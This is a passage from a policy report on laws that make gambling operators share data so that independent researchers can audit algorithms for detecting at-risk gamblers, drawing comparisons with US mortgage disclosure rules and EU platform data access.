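
| | Section 97 (2011) | 2024 amendment | Bettor Health Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies data | casinos | sports-betting operators | online sportsbooks |
| How often | not stated | not stated | every year |
| Deadline for the first step | none | contract by 31 March 2025 | none |
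| Details specific to sports betting | none | none | whether each bet was in-play, whether it was a parlay |
| Game names and makers | removed | removed | no clause |
| Operators' risk scores | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Duty to act on findings | none | good-faith effort | none |

An in-play bet is one that a customer places after the match has started, and a parlay combines several bets that must all win. The bill would also have sportsbooks report the local time of play, which would let researchers identify late-night gambling, one of the nine markers that the British operators settled on. The yearly supply of data is the bill's most important advance over section 97. Yearly updates are still infrequent for testing a system that is meant to react within a session, but researchers would get new records without having to negotiate for them.

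The bill sets no date for the first delivery and no data format, so Gottlieb's complaint about the casinos would apply again. Its list of behaviours leaves out deposits, withdrawals and the use of limits, although payment markers had the strongest evidence in the commission's own report on AI. The list is open-ended, like the one in section 97, so the commission could add these fields. The bill also repeats the faulty zip-code clause of 2011.

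The bill's first section would remove in-play bets from the definition of legal sports betting, along with proposition bets, which are bets on particular events within a match. If the whole bill passed, legal sportsbooks would have no in-play bets to report, so the reporting rule would matter mainly if legislators dropped the ban before passing the bill.

The data clause is in a bill that the industry has strong reasons to oppose, so legislators might well drop part of it. The bill would raise the tax on online sports betting from 20% to 51%, ban advertising during televised matches, and bar customers from betting more than $1,000 a day or $10,000 a month unless the operator had first checked that they could afford it. Supplying a yearly file of records would cost operators little by comparison. The data clause might stand a better chance as a separate bill, though the failure of the 2024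 amendment is a reason for doubt.

NEPM reported in late July 2026 that the Bettor Health Act was pending. If the bill does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters would have to file it again.

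## Can independent evaluators use the data other gambling regulators collect?

Massachusetts law names research as a reason for collecting casino records. Most laws elsewhere that make gambling operators store or hand over account data have other purposes. Some let a regulator supervise operators, for example by checking that they pay the right tax and run fair games. Others protect individual customers by having the companies they gamble with share information about them.

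The purpose for which a regulator collects data affects what the records contain and who may see them. A regulator can check a tax bill without knowing which customers had gambling problems, so records for supervision need no PGSI scores or other labels. A scheme that protects someone across several sites has to identify that person, but it can work without betting records. Data protection law in the EU and Britain allows organisations to reuse personal data for scientific research under safeguards, but does not oblige them to give researchers access. A regulator may therefore hold most of the data an evaluator needs but have no duty, and sometimes no clear power, to share it.

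### Records for inspectors

The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa), requires licensed operators to use a control database (Controle Data Bank). Ghaharian and colleagues cite it as an example of regulators requiring operators to store data centrally for audit, by which they seem to mean inspections by the regulator, not outside tests of algorithms. France and Denmark have similar requirements for online gambling. French operators must archive records of play on a server in France, and Danish operators must save them in a system called SAFE, which the Danish regulator can read. When Ghaharian and colleagues discuss laws that open such records to researchers, their only example is section 97 in Massachusetts.

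Regulators can still publish their own findings. In January 2025 the Ksa released data on risky gambling, which Public Gaming's *Directorate-General for the Regulation of Gambling (DGOJ), is creating tools* (2025) summarises under five headings: intensity, loss of control, increases in gambling, the operator's behaviour and features of the games. The Ksa found average values "not very helpful", because what players did on an average day was often not the problem. This may partly explain why so few bwin customers crossed the British operators' risk threshold on an average day. An evaluator who received only monthly or yearly totals would also miss much of the risky play.

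Spain has a similar divide between what its regulator, the Directorate General for the Regulation of Gambling (DGOJ), can see and what it publishes. Under the rules that followed the 2011 gambling law, operators must have an internal control system that records all operations and transactions, according to an explanatory report by the DGOJ posted on a European Commission website. The Spanish version of the report adds that the law provides for secondary units of an operator's systems to be in Spain so that the regulator can verify the information.

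The public sees much less. The DGOJ's programme for 2026–2030 lists a yearly profile of online players, which the regulator has published since 2014, and two surveys of how common gambling is. A yearly profile can show that more young people have started to gamble, but nobody can run a detection algorithm on it.

### Spain's single detection model

Royal Decree 176/2023 of 14 March 2023, on safer gambling environments, is the legal basis for the DGOJ's plan to make every nationally licensed online operator run the same model (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). Article 24 covers the detection of risky behaviour, and article 25 covers the measures that must follow. The decree's third final provision requires the DGOJ to develop a detection mechanism, and the regulator had two years to do so.

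The decree sets separate messages, monthly summaries and limits on payment methods for "intensive" gambling. Mikel Arana, who heads the DGOJ, has described heavy gamblers as people who spend more than €600 in three weeks. Anyone with the account data could check whether an operator had applied a rule like that correctly. Risky behaviour is harder to define, so operators currently use their own criteria to detect it.

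The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Spanish Gambling Regulator works on a standardized mechanism* (2025), reports that the regulator found these criteria varied so much that a player's protection depended on which site they used. At a conference in June 2025, Arana said that the vast majority of operators had ignored their existing obligations, according to SoloAzar's *Gaming in Spain 2025* (2025).

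### Where the regulator got its labels

The DGOJ went to organisations that treat or support people with gambling disorders, so it did not have to rely on self-exclusions or on operators' willingness to send out surveys. One agreement is with FEJAR, a federation of associations for people with gambling problems (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). It refers to consents that FEJAR had collected from members who had received treatment, and provides a grant of up to €100,000, funded by gambling administration fees. The DGOJ made a similar agreement with AZAJER, a treatment centre (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023).

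The Spanish project produced a set of gambling histories from 506 people with a clinical diagnosis. These histories are probably the most useful part of the project for building a benchmark dataset, because a diagnosis is better evidence of harm than a self-exclusion, which people request for many reasons. The maximum grant to FEJAR was small for a national project, although it can't have covered the whole cost. Massachusetts could try the same approach, since section 97 does not provide for labels.

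People who reach treatment have usually had problems for some time, so a model trained on this sample may be poor at spotting people whose problems are just beginning. The people in the sample may also be older than the players Arana worries about most. He said participation among people aged 18 to 25 grew by 88% in 2024, and few of those new players can have been through treatment by 2023, when the DGOJ began gathering consents.

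### How the model works

The 2025 draft specifies XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, according to SBC News' *DGOJ advances AI Gambling Risks Project on unclear timeline* (2025). XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs to get a score. The inputs include the frequency and intensity of sessions, changes in stakes after wins or losses, and the size and timing of deposits and withdrawals.

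The DGOJ trains the model centrally, and each operator then runs it on its own customers. Evans (2026), in *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation*, reports that operators would have to run the model in the first seven days of every month, using the previous 183 days of account activity. Once the model flags a customer, the operator must contact them, stop offering them promotions and stop treating them as a VIP. A DGOJ (2026) press release also mentions limits on certain payment methods.

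A monthly run is slow compared with systems like Entain's, which react to unusual deposits as they happen. An operator could run the model on 1 March and not again until 7 April, so a customer who began to gamble recklessly on 2 March could go more than five weeks before being assessed again. The new system is supposed to replace operators' own monitoring, according to SBC News (2026). If operators switched off their real-time triggers, some customers could be worse protected than before.

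The model also covers only private online gambling, so it leaves out the SELAE and ONCE lotteries, although lotteries are the most common form of gambling among Spanish adults. SBC News quotes its Spanish sister publication, which called this a "glaring regulatory blind spot". Draw lotteries are slow and generally less harmful than slots, so the exclusion matters less for harm than the number of players suggests.

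### The only published performance figure

In June 2025 Arana said the model was over 80% accurate. The DGOJ does not seem to have published the model's sensitivity or precision. On its own, the accuracy figure is no more informative than Sustainable Interaction's identical claim for its commercial system.

The meaning of "over 80%" accuracy depends on the players with whom the DGOJ compared the 506, and SoloAzar's report does not describe them. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of at-risk players and 80% of everyone else. According to Public Gaming, Spain had almost two million active online players in 2024. If 5% of two million players were at risk, the model would find 80,000 of the 100,000 and wrongly flag 380,000 others, who would lose promotions and perhaps a payment method. Only about 17% of its flags would be right. The real model could be much better, but an accuracy of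 "over 80%" does not rule out results this poor.

The figure is also out of date, because the model has changed since then.

| Date | Variables | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 81 | academic experts validating the model; launch planned for early 2026 |
| September 2025 | more than 60 | first public consultation; no launch date |
| October 2026 | 48 | second public consultation, after a data protection review |

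The last count comes from *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm* (Tupikova, 2026). Using fewer variables can make a model easier to explain and less intrusive, and may reduce performance only slightly because many gambling markers overlap. But nobody outside the project can tell whether the 48-variable version still reaches 80%.

### Late, and still a draft

The notice that opened the procedure, Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Juego* (2025), gave the public 20 days to comment and the DGOJ three months from 19 August 2025 to decide. That period ended in November 2025 without a binding model. Arana was still presenting the project at a conference in Rome in April 2026, and the second consultation ran from 13 to 22 October 2026. The DGOJ did not appear to have adopted the final resolution by early December. Spain must hold a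 general election by summer 2027, and a new government might have other priorities.

Some of the delay is justified. Evans reports that the 2025 comments raised the issues of the model's costs and accuracy, which a regulator ought to take seriously when it imposes one model on a whole industry. A data protection review is also hard to skip when the training data reveal who has had treatment for gambling. Still, more than three and a half years after a legal mandate set a two-year target, there is no working system, a pattern also seen in Massachusetts.

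### Who can audit the regulator's model?

Ghaharian and colleagues present Spain as a warning to the industry, arguing that regulators will take more control if companies do not become more transparent. Having every operator run the same model would end the argument over which company's system is better, but without measuring how well any of those systems works. The DGOJ does not seem to have published a comparison between its model and the commercial systems it would replace, some of which may be better.

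The need for an outside check also grows once a model is mandatory. An operator that ran the model and acted on every flag could argue that it had done what the law required, even if the model had missed a customer who was losing heavily. DLA Piper sees legal certainty as a benefit. An operator that suspends a risky customer's account may now have to persuade a court that its own criteria were sound, but in future it could rely on an official resolution. Courts would then have less reason to examine the criteria, which would weaken one of the few existing checks.

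Several groups could examine parts of the model. The DGOJ says it works with universities and international experts, and academics were validating the model in 2025. They may have done this well, but the DGOJ chose them, and outsiders can't judge the results without a published report. Any person or company could comment on the design in the consultations, for example by objecting to a variable or a threshold, but they couldn't count the model's mistakes without data.

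Operators will be able to see which of their customers the model flags. They have a commercial reason to complain about false alarms but little reason to report the customers it misses, whom they may not be able to identify anyway.

An audit would need the trained model, exact definitions of its 48 variables and a set of labelled players whom the DGOJ had not used in training. The DGOJ could publish the model and the definitions without exposing anyone's records, provided it checked that the model did not reveal individual histories. Researchers could then test the model on players in other countries. Ghaharian and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect at-risk gamblers in countries absent from their training data, though training on local data can improve performance. A poor result abroad would therefore not prove that the model fails in Spain.

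A fair test in Spain would need new labelled players. The DGOJ could get them as it did before, by asking treatment associations for consents, but with wording that allows independent evaluators to use the records. A single model has the advantage that one successful audit would cover every licensed online operator in the country, but an undetected flaw would also affect them all.

### Customers who use several operators

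Spain's model, like the systems it would replace, analyzes each operator's records separately. It would therefore cover only part of the gambling of players who use more than one operator. According to IMGL, an association of gambling lawyers, 31% of players in Spain do so.

Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 520/2026* (2026), a separate measure of 24 June, deals with part of this problem by introducing deposit limits that apply to each player across all operators. The draft included a 12-month transition, and the DGOJ planned nine months of testing because of the technical difficulty. The DGOJ acknowledged that joint limits might lead players to settle with larger operators at the expense of smaller ones.

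Enforcing a joint deposit limit requires a system that tracks each player's deposits across the licensed market. Those records could help evaluators, since almost no other gambling dataset has this coverage. But the system exists to enforce limits, and researchers would need a separate legal route to its records.

Britain considered a more ambitious version. *Single Consumer View*, advice to the Gambling Commission, called it a major flaw that each operator can see only activity on its own website or app. It said the average mobile gambler has four gambling apps and the average problem gambler uses many more. It proposed a central service to which every licensed operator would send customers' identities and individual bets in a standard format. The service would combine the records and return harm scores.

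The larger operators would have owned the service through an arm's-length joint venture, so that no operator could see its rivals' transactions. The Gambling Commission would have set the standards. The service would have collected nearly all the raw material for a benchmark dataset and kept it up to date. The proposal left research on markers of harm to the Commission and did not mention outside access to the records.

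### The repository that Britain did not build

Another adviser, the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, which advised the Commission, did support a "mandatory data repository" that would open more online gambling data to a wider range of independent researchers. The board expected a repository to replace ad hoc requests to operators and to increase the number of academics able to study gambling. The recommendation is in the Gambling Commission's *Transparency and evaluation*, which is undated but refers back to the board's advice on the 2019 national strategy for reducing gambling harm.

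The board also wanted the Commission to publish operators' assurance statements, in which companies describe how they keep customers safe. The Commission kept these confidential and mostly gave feedback on them verbally. British researchers therefore could not grade them the way researchers had graded the Swedish operators' action plans.

Britain does not appear to have set up the repository. The closest equivalent was the one-off Patterns of Play study. The Commission pressed the industry to create a central service, which it came to call the single customer view, instead of passing a rule. In 2020 it challenged operators to build a system that could identify at-risk customers across companies. The result, GamProtect, is much narrower than the original proposal.

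### What GamProtect shares

GamProtect relies on what customers tell operators rather than on an algorithm. Payment Expert's *Why Britain's gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* reports that an operator closes a customer's account when the customer says they have a gambling addiction, are seeking treatment or should not gamble because of a medical condition. The operator then sends GamProtect the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and telephone number, along with a unique identifier and a flag that marks the closure. Other participating operators check their live customer databases against these details and close any matching accounts.

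The list holds no bets, deposits or risk scores. An evaluator with a full copy of it could not test any detection system.

The legal basis is also specific to protection. According to GamProtect's privacy notice, operators use the general data on the basis of their "legitimate interests" in protecting customers from harm, a ground that lets organisations use personal data without consent. A closure on health grounds reveals something about a person's health, so the operators also rely on a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows the use of health data to safeguard people at risk, where this is in the substantial public interest. Neither ground was written for studies of algorithms, so a researcher would need a separate one.

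Operators took several years to reach this stage. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, examined the plan in its "sandbox", a programme that helps organisations work out whether a new use of data is lawful. A pilot began in 2023 with Flutter, Entain, bet365 and William Hill, and Broadway Gaming and Betway joined later. The system matches a listed person against customer databases for an initial five years, which can be extended to 35, and then archives the record for seven more.

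By September 2024 operators had flagged 5,527 customers through GamProtect, and at least one other operator had matched 88% of them. The match rate shows that most of these people had accounts elsewhere, which supports the argument for looking across operators, but it doesn't show how much they gambled on those accounts. GamProtect presumably reaches a tiny share of the gamblers who are in trouble, since the seven operators in Patterns of Play had more than ten million active accounts between them in a single year. It also can't help gamblers who tell nobody about their trouble, and player risk detection is meant to find those people.

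The GamProtect closures could still serve evaluators as labels of harm. Closing an account after disclosing an addiction is a clearer sign of harm than self-excluding without giving a reason. If operators linked these closures to the earlier account data, researchers could test whether a detection system had flagged the customer before the disclosure. This would measure how early a system flags people who eventually ask for help, but not how well it finds people who never do.

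Operators seem unlikely to contribute to a research repository voluntarily, because they would get little in return. Payment Expert compares GamProtect with Cifas, a British non-profit through which banks and insurers share confirmed cases of fraud. Cifas members must file their own cases to search everyone else's, so each member gains from what the others contribute. GamProtect's members also gain, because they learn from rivals' flags about customers they might later be fined for ignoring. A research repository offers operators no similar benefit, which is a good reason to make contributions compulsory, as the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling proposed.

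## What do data-disclosure laws for lending and online platforms show?

Mortgage lenders in the United States and the largest online platforms in the European Union already have legal duties to share data for outside scrutiny. A lender's software helps to decide who gets a loan and a platform's software ranks what people see, whereas a gambling operator's detection system is meant to protect customers. An auditor of a lender therefore looks mainly for unfair decisions, while an auditor of a gambling operator looks for people the system missed. The two laws are still useful evidence of what outsiders can learn when companies must supply data.

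### What American lenders must report

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires lenders to report on their mortgage business so that the public can judge whether they are meeting local housing needs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now administers the act, traces its history in *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019). At first, lenders only had to make totals available at their branches. In 1989, Congress required them to report loan applications and the race, sex and income of applicants, and regulators published the first loan-by-loan records in October 1991. Lenders did not have to report credit scores until the 2018 data.

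The 2018 data also added the results of automated underwriting systems, which estimate a loan's risk and recommend whether to approve it. Most applications go through one of three systems, which belong to the government-backed bodies Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration. A lender that uses an automated system must report which one and what it recommended.

The duty covers banks, credit unions and for-profit nonbank lenders, with exemptions for small ones. Banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less do not have to collect the data in 2026. Banks and credit unions that made fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages in each of the previous two years can leave out 26 of the 48 data points.

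Lenders report on a fixed calendar. They had from 1 January to 2 March 2026 to file their data for 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB launches 2025 HMDA database platform* (2026), and those with at least 60,000 applications and loans a year must file quarterly. On 31 March the CFPB published the records of about 4,768 lenders, according to the firm's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026). Anyone can download all of them in a single file without applying. The public therefore had a year of national lending data three months after the year ended, whereas the wait for Patterns of Play was about twenty months.

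Lenders also risk a penalty for bad data. Compliance Week's *All HMDA articles* lists a $12 million penalty for Bank of America, which allegedly reported false data, and a proposed $3.95 million fine for Freedom Mortgage over repeated errors. In the voluntary gambling studies, researchers had to accept whatever gaps they found.

### What the public file leaves out

The CFPB removes seven fields before publication: the loan's identifier, the application date, the date of the lender's decision, the property's address, the credit score, the loan officer's identifier and the result of automated underwriting. It publishes others less precisely, with loan amounts in $10,000 bands and ages in ranges. It gives the ratio of an applicant's debt payments to income exactly if it is between 36% and just under 50%, and as a range otherwise.

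The CFPB makes these choices using what it calls a balancing test. It considers changing a field if publication would make applicants much easier to identify, or would reveal something harmful or sensitive about them that is not already public. It then weighs that risk against the field's value for the act's purposes. The risk of identification is real. Federal Reserve researchers found in 2005 that more than 90% of the loan records in a year's public data were unique. In a 2017 paper, Anthony Yezer matched the data to public records in one census tract and identified 72% of the borrowers who had loans from the same lender.

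Some lenders' representatives wanted the CFPB to publish the new fields only as totals, and one wanted it to publish none of them. Consumer advocates replied that decades of publication had produced no evidence of harm to borrowers. The Greenlining Institute (2017) and other groups asked the agency to publish key fields it planned to withhold, or to consider separate datasets that would help answer fair-lending questions. The CFPB withheld the credit scores and underwriting results.

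### Auditing lenders with and without credit scores

In 2021 The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, used the public file to look for racial bias. In *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, Martinez and Kirchner analysed more than two million 2019 applications for conventional home-purchase loans, holding 17 factors constant. They found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White ones. The figures were 70% for Native American, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander, and 40% for Latino applicants. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body, called the data "flawed" (Centopani, 2021, *Report Finds Racial Bias in Mortgage AI Decisioning; MBA Fires Back*).

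The objection was partly valid, because applicants who looked alike in the public file could have very different credit scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, three Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), used the full, confidential version to study nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants, whose average credit score was 685, and 8% of White applicants, whose average was 726.

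The table gives the difference between each group's rejection rate and that of White applicants, in percentage points, as the economists added controls.

| Factors held constant | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Underwriting system's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, county and others | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

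If 8% of White applicants are rejected, a gap of two percentage points would make a Black applicant roughly 25% more likely to be turned down, compared with The Markup's figure of 80%. This conversion is crude, and the samples differ. Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing and government-insured loans, which The Markup did not, and left out applications that had not gone through one of the three main underwriting systems. Those choices could explain some of the difference.

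There is better evidence that the withheld fields mattered. When Bhutta and colleagues used only the fields that lenders reported before 2018, they could explain little of the gap. They also cite two academic studies that did not control for credit scores and found gaps of 7 points or more. The Markup's results suggested that lenders often treated similar applicants differently, but the full data, including the confidential fields, show that most of the gap reflects differences in credit risk that lenders were allowed to consider.

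The economists think even the remaining 2 points overstate discrimination. The underwriting systems cannot consider race, yet they rejected Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. They must have been responding to something HMDA does not record, such as cash reserves. Among the 100 largest lenders, those strictest with White applicants also tended to have the largest racial gaps, and the gaps at the least strict lenders were close to zero. Strict lending standards explain this pattern better than prejudice does.

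These arguments are good but not conclusive. Lenders often attributed the extra rejections to incomplete applications or trouble verifying information, and both may depend on how much staff helped the applicant. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have redone paperwork because of delays. The study also covers only whether lenders treat people with the same risk factors differently. A uniform rule can still exclude more minority applicants than necessary, and credit scores can reflect earlier discrimination. The final version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) in the *Journal of Finance*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

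### The algorithm's output as a compulsory field

Because lenders must report the software's recommendations, the economists could separate them from the staff's decisions. Lenders rejected about 7% of the applicants the software had accepted and about 60% of those it had not. Minority applicants fared worse than comparable White applicants in both groups, so the gaps arose partly after the software made its recommendations.

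Patterns of Play had no risk scores, so it could not do the same. HMDA is a precedent for legally requiring companies to report such scores. A gambling regulator could require each operator to report the name and version of its detection system, the score it gave each customer and what staff did next.

HMDA also has a serious gap, because lenders do not report whether borrowers later repaid. Bhutta and colleagues had to get repayment data elsewhere, and could match it to only 48 institutions and not to individual loans. HMDA data can therefore show whom the software turned away, but an auditor cannot tell from them alone whether the software predicted risk well. This matters less for an audit of discrimination, which compares how lenders treated similar people, than it would for an audit of player risk detection, which needs labels.

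The more informative audit came from economists inside the Federal Reserve system, who are independent of the lenders. Journalists or academics with only the public file cannot rerun the last two rows of the table, so they have to take the confidential part on trust.

### Pressure on the American data since 2025

The second Trump administration has tried to shrink the CFPB, including by attempting to fire up to 90% of its staff, but HMDA data collection has so far continued. *HMDA Submissions Continue Even as CFPB Faces Blockade* (Clark, 2025) reported in March 2025 that lenders were still filing, and that those who stopped risked action by the states or a later administration. In July the agency put its top fair-lending official on leave, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Fair Lending Official Who Raised Data Issues Put on Leave* (2025). He had raised concerns about the management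 of the HMDA database in a court affidavit, though it was unclear why he was put on leave. The 2025 data still came out on schedule.

The next change may be to which lenders must report. An executive order of 13 March 2026, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (White House, 2026), directed the CFPB to consider exempting more of the smaller banks, excluding inquiries that fall short of an application, and strengthening privacy protections. The order sets no new exemption threshold, but it defines smaller banks as those with less than $100 billion in assets, so the threshold could rise far above $59 million. *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) mentions no such proposal in its summary of the CFPB's July 2026 agenda. This is only weak evidence that no proposal is coming, because that agenda was a delayed version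 of the one for autumn 2025.

The CFPB has already narrowed a newer collection, on lending to small businesses. A rule of 1 May 2026 dropped five data points, including the reasons for rejections and the price of loans, and lenders need not comply until January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The agency says it plans to expand the collection gradually, as happened with HMDA. It had required the five data points at its own discretion. Gambling legislators who want risk scores in a dataset would be safer naming them in the act, since a later regulator can drop data points that an earlier one added.

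### Access on request in the European Union

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They may use it to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and to assess whether the companies' measures against those risks work. Assessing these measures is similar to auditing a gambling operator, because a platform that says its software keeps harmful videos away from children is making the same sort of claim as an operator that says its software finds gamblers in trouble.

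An application goes through four steps:

1. A researcher applies to the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, of the country where the platform has its EU base. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial assessment.
2. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work, can keep the data secure, needs the data requested, and will publish the results free of charge.
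3. The coordinator in the platform's home country makes the final decision and, if satisfied, sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and the coordinator then has 15 days to rule on them.

A platform may ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant security weaknesses or endanger confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way of meeting the request. A gambling operator under a similar law would probably use the trade-secrets ground to protect its risk scores, and the regulator would have to decide how much secrecy to allow for a safety system.

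Ireland's coordinator has an unusually large role because Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their EU bases there. The system therefore depends heavily on how well this one regulator handles applications from researchers across Europe.

Researchers could not use this route in practice until the European Commission's detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025, three years after the act. The rules created a common portal for applications, required platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, and gave coordinators 80 working days to decide whether to send a request. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited until about the end of February 2026 for that decision, and the platform could then have objected. The coordinator also decides how researchers get access, for example through a secure research environment, a computer system from which they can't take the data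 away.

Another part of Article 40 lets researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. The first enforcement concerned this public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Neither case shows how the Commission would treat a platform that resisted a request for internal records.

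### Yearly publication or access on request?

| | HMDA | Article 40, internal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When companies supply data | every year | after each approved request |
| Who chooses the fields | Congress and the CFPB, in advance | the researcher, with the regulator's approval |
| Who can use the data | anyone for the public file, government for the full file | the approved researchers |
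| Sensitive fields | missing from the public file | available under safeguards |
| Company's chance to object | when the agency writes the rules | after every request |

A benchmark dataset needs a standing collection. Critics and defenders of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) can argue about the same lenders in the same years because they all use data from one collection in one format. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, two teams with different questions would receive different extracts, and neither could check its method on the other's data without making another request. Access on request would better suit a one-off investigation of a single operator.

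Requests are, however, more flexible than standing datasets. A researcher can ask about a product that launched last month, whereas lawmakers have to anticipate what a standing dataset should contain. The HMDA data, for example, lacked credit scores for decades, though those scores would have explained much of what researchers saw.

A public file like HMDA's would not work for gambling. The CFPB removes the dates from mortgage records because they make people easier to identify, and researchers can study rejection rates without them. A detection algorithm needs dates and times because late-night play and several deposits in an hour are among the signs it uses. Making gambling records safe enough for anyone to download would probably remove much of what an evaluator needs.

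A gambling mandate could instead require all operators to submit data every year, with fines for bad data, and require vetting like that in Article 40 for anyone who wants to use the full records. Section 97 in Massachusetts already does part of this, though it has no yearly schedule. Operators could raise trade-secret objections once, when the regulator set the fields, so the regulator would not have to settle the same dispute for every research team. Researchers could make special requests for data missing from the yearly file, and the fields they kept requesting would be good candidates for the next year's file.

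## What must the data contain to be usable for evaluation?

Anyone who drafts a data-sharing mandate has to decide which fields operators must supply. The most detailed proposal for gambling comes from Ghaharian and colleagues, who want several benchmark datasets instead of one because operators use detection algorithms for different jobs. Their datasets would vary along three dimensions:

- Time is the length of play that the records cover. A single session can show someone depositing again and again to win back losses, and a year of records shows how the losses add up.
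- Engagement level is how often, how regularly and for how long a customer has gambled with the operator.
- Gambling vertical is the industry's term for a type of product, mainly lottery, casino or sports betting.

The data must show each person's level of engagement, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. If a test mixes daily players with people who bet twice a year, an algorithm can do well by telling the two groups apart, which an operator could do by counting bets. Finding the regular players with gambling problems is harder and more useful. The data must also identify the type of product, because earlier studies suggest that models built for one kind of gambling outperform general ones.

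Ghaharian and colleagues sketch four example datasets. A universal one would suit an operator that sells every kind of product and runs one algorithm on all its customers. A second would cover only lottery players. A third would cover heavily engaged players with months of records, whom data scientists usually study because the data are plentiful. The fourth would test whether an algorithm can predict harm months ahead from a customer's first days.

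### The early-detection dataset

In the early-detection example, an algorithm uses a customer's first seven days of play to predict whether that person will score 5 or more on the PGSI six months after joining. A harder version uses only the first day. Ghaharian and colleagues wrote an example dataset description for an imaginary online casino, with 105,677 sessions by 5,465 players and twelve fields. The fields are shown here with invented values for one session.

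| Field | Sample record |
| --- | --- |
| Player ID | P-02917 |
| Product | slots |
| Start time (UTC) | 2 March 2026, 23:41 |
| End time (UTC) | 3 March 2026, 00:58 |
| Bet count | 612 |
| Total staked | €489.60 |
| Net outcome | –€74.20 |
| Transaction type | deposit |
| Transaction amount | €50 |
| Transaction method | card |
| Transaction status | approved |
| Risk flag at six months | 1 (PGSI of 5 or more) |

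The algorithm gets the first eleven fields for every session in the week and has to predict the twelfth.

A real dataset would need some changes to this illustrative specimen. Each row describes a session, but the four transaction fields describe one payment, so if P-02917 deposited three times that night, the row would have no room for two of the deposits. Repeated deposits are among the more useful signs of problem gambling. In the online casino that Auer and Griffiths studied, problem gamblers made 1.41 deposits per session and other players 1.04. Payments therefore need their own table, which evaluators can match to sessions by player and time. The clock times also need a time zone, because 23:41 UTC on that date is late at night in London but early evening in Boston.

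The specimen has no field for limits or breaks either. Among the problem gamblers in Auer and Griffiths's data, 46% had taken a break from play in the previous 30 days, compared with 12% of the other players. Probably as a result, the problem gamblers staked less than half as much over the month (€3,253 against €7,032), although they lost more on the days they played. A model without data on breaks might therefore treat low monthly stakes as a sign of problem gambling.

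The timing of the label also matters, because the PGSI normally asks about the past twelve months. A survey six months after registration therefore includes the six months before the customer joined. Someone who arrived with a gambling problem from another site would be labelled high-risk, and an algorithm that flagged them would seem to have predicted a problem that already existed. An operator should still want to find that person, but the test would not show whether the algorithm detects new problems early. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest repeating surveys to test whether models predict customers' moves into and out of risk. That would require a first survey around the time of registration, and operators would probably object to asking new customers whether gambling has harmed their health.

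Some evidence suggests that a week of data can be enough. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, the plan for a review, cites work in which the first seven days of data predicted later high-risk gambling. But that work used only account data, so it predicted risky play rather than harm that players reported.

### Choosing the label

Ghaharian and colleagues identify three kinds of label in use.

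| Label | What it records | How it misleads | Cost to collect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-exclusion | a customer's request to be barred | some people ask for other reasons, and many people in trouble never ask | almost nothing, since operators hold it already |
| Survey score | what customers say about their gambling and its effects | careless or guarded answers | invitations, rewards and months of waiting |
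| Behavioural threshold | whether play crossed a line that somebody set | the algorithm can often see the answer in its own inputs | nothing beyond the account data |

Two Swedish surveys show that self-exclusion poorly matches scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), where 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Since 2019, Swedes have been able to bar themselves from all licensed gambling operators through a national register, Spelpaus. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed regular online gamblers, and *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed a wider group.

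| | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 997 people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year | 1,505 people who had gambled at least once in the past year |
| Had ever self-excluded | 65 | 135 |
| Self-excluders who scored 8 or more | 26 (40%) | 75 (56%) |
| Self-excluders who scored 0 to 2 | 20 (31%) | 27 (20%) |
| All who scored 8 or more | 94 | 198 |
| Of these, had never self-excluded | 68 (72%) | 123 (62%) |

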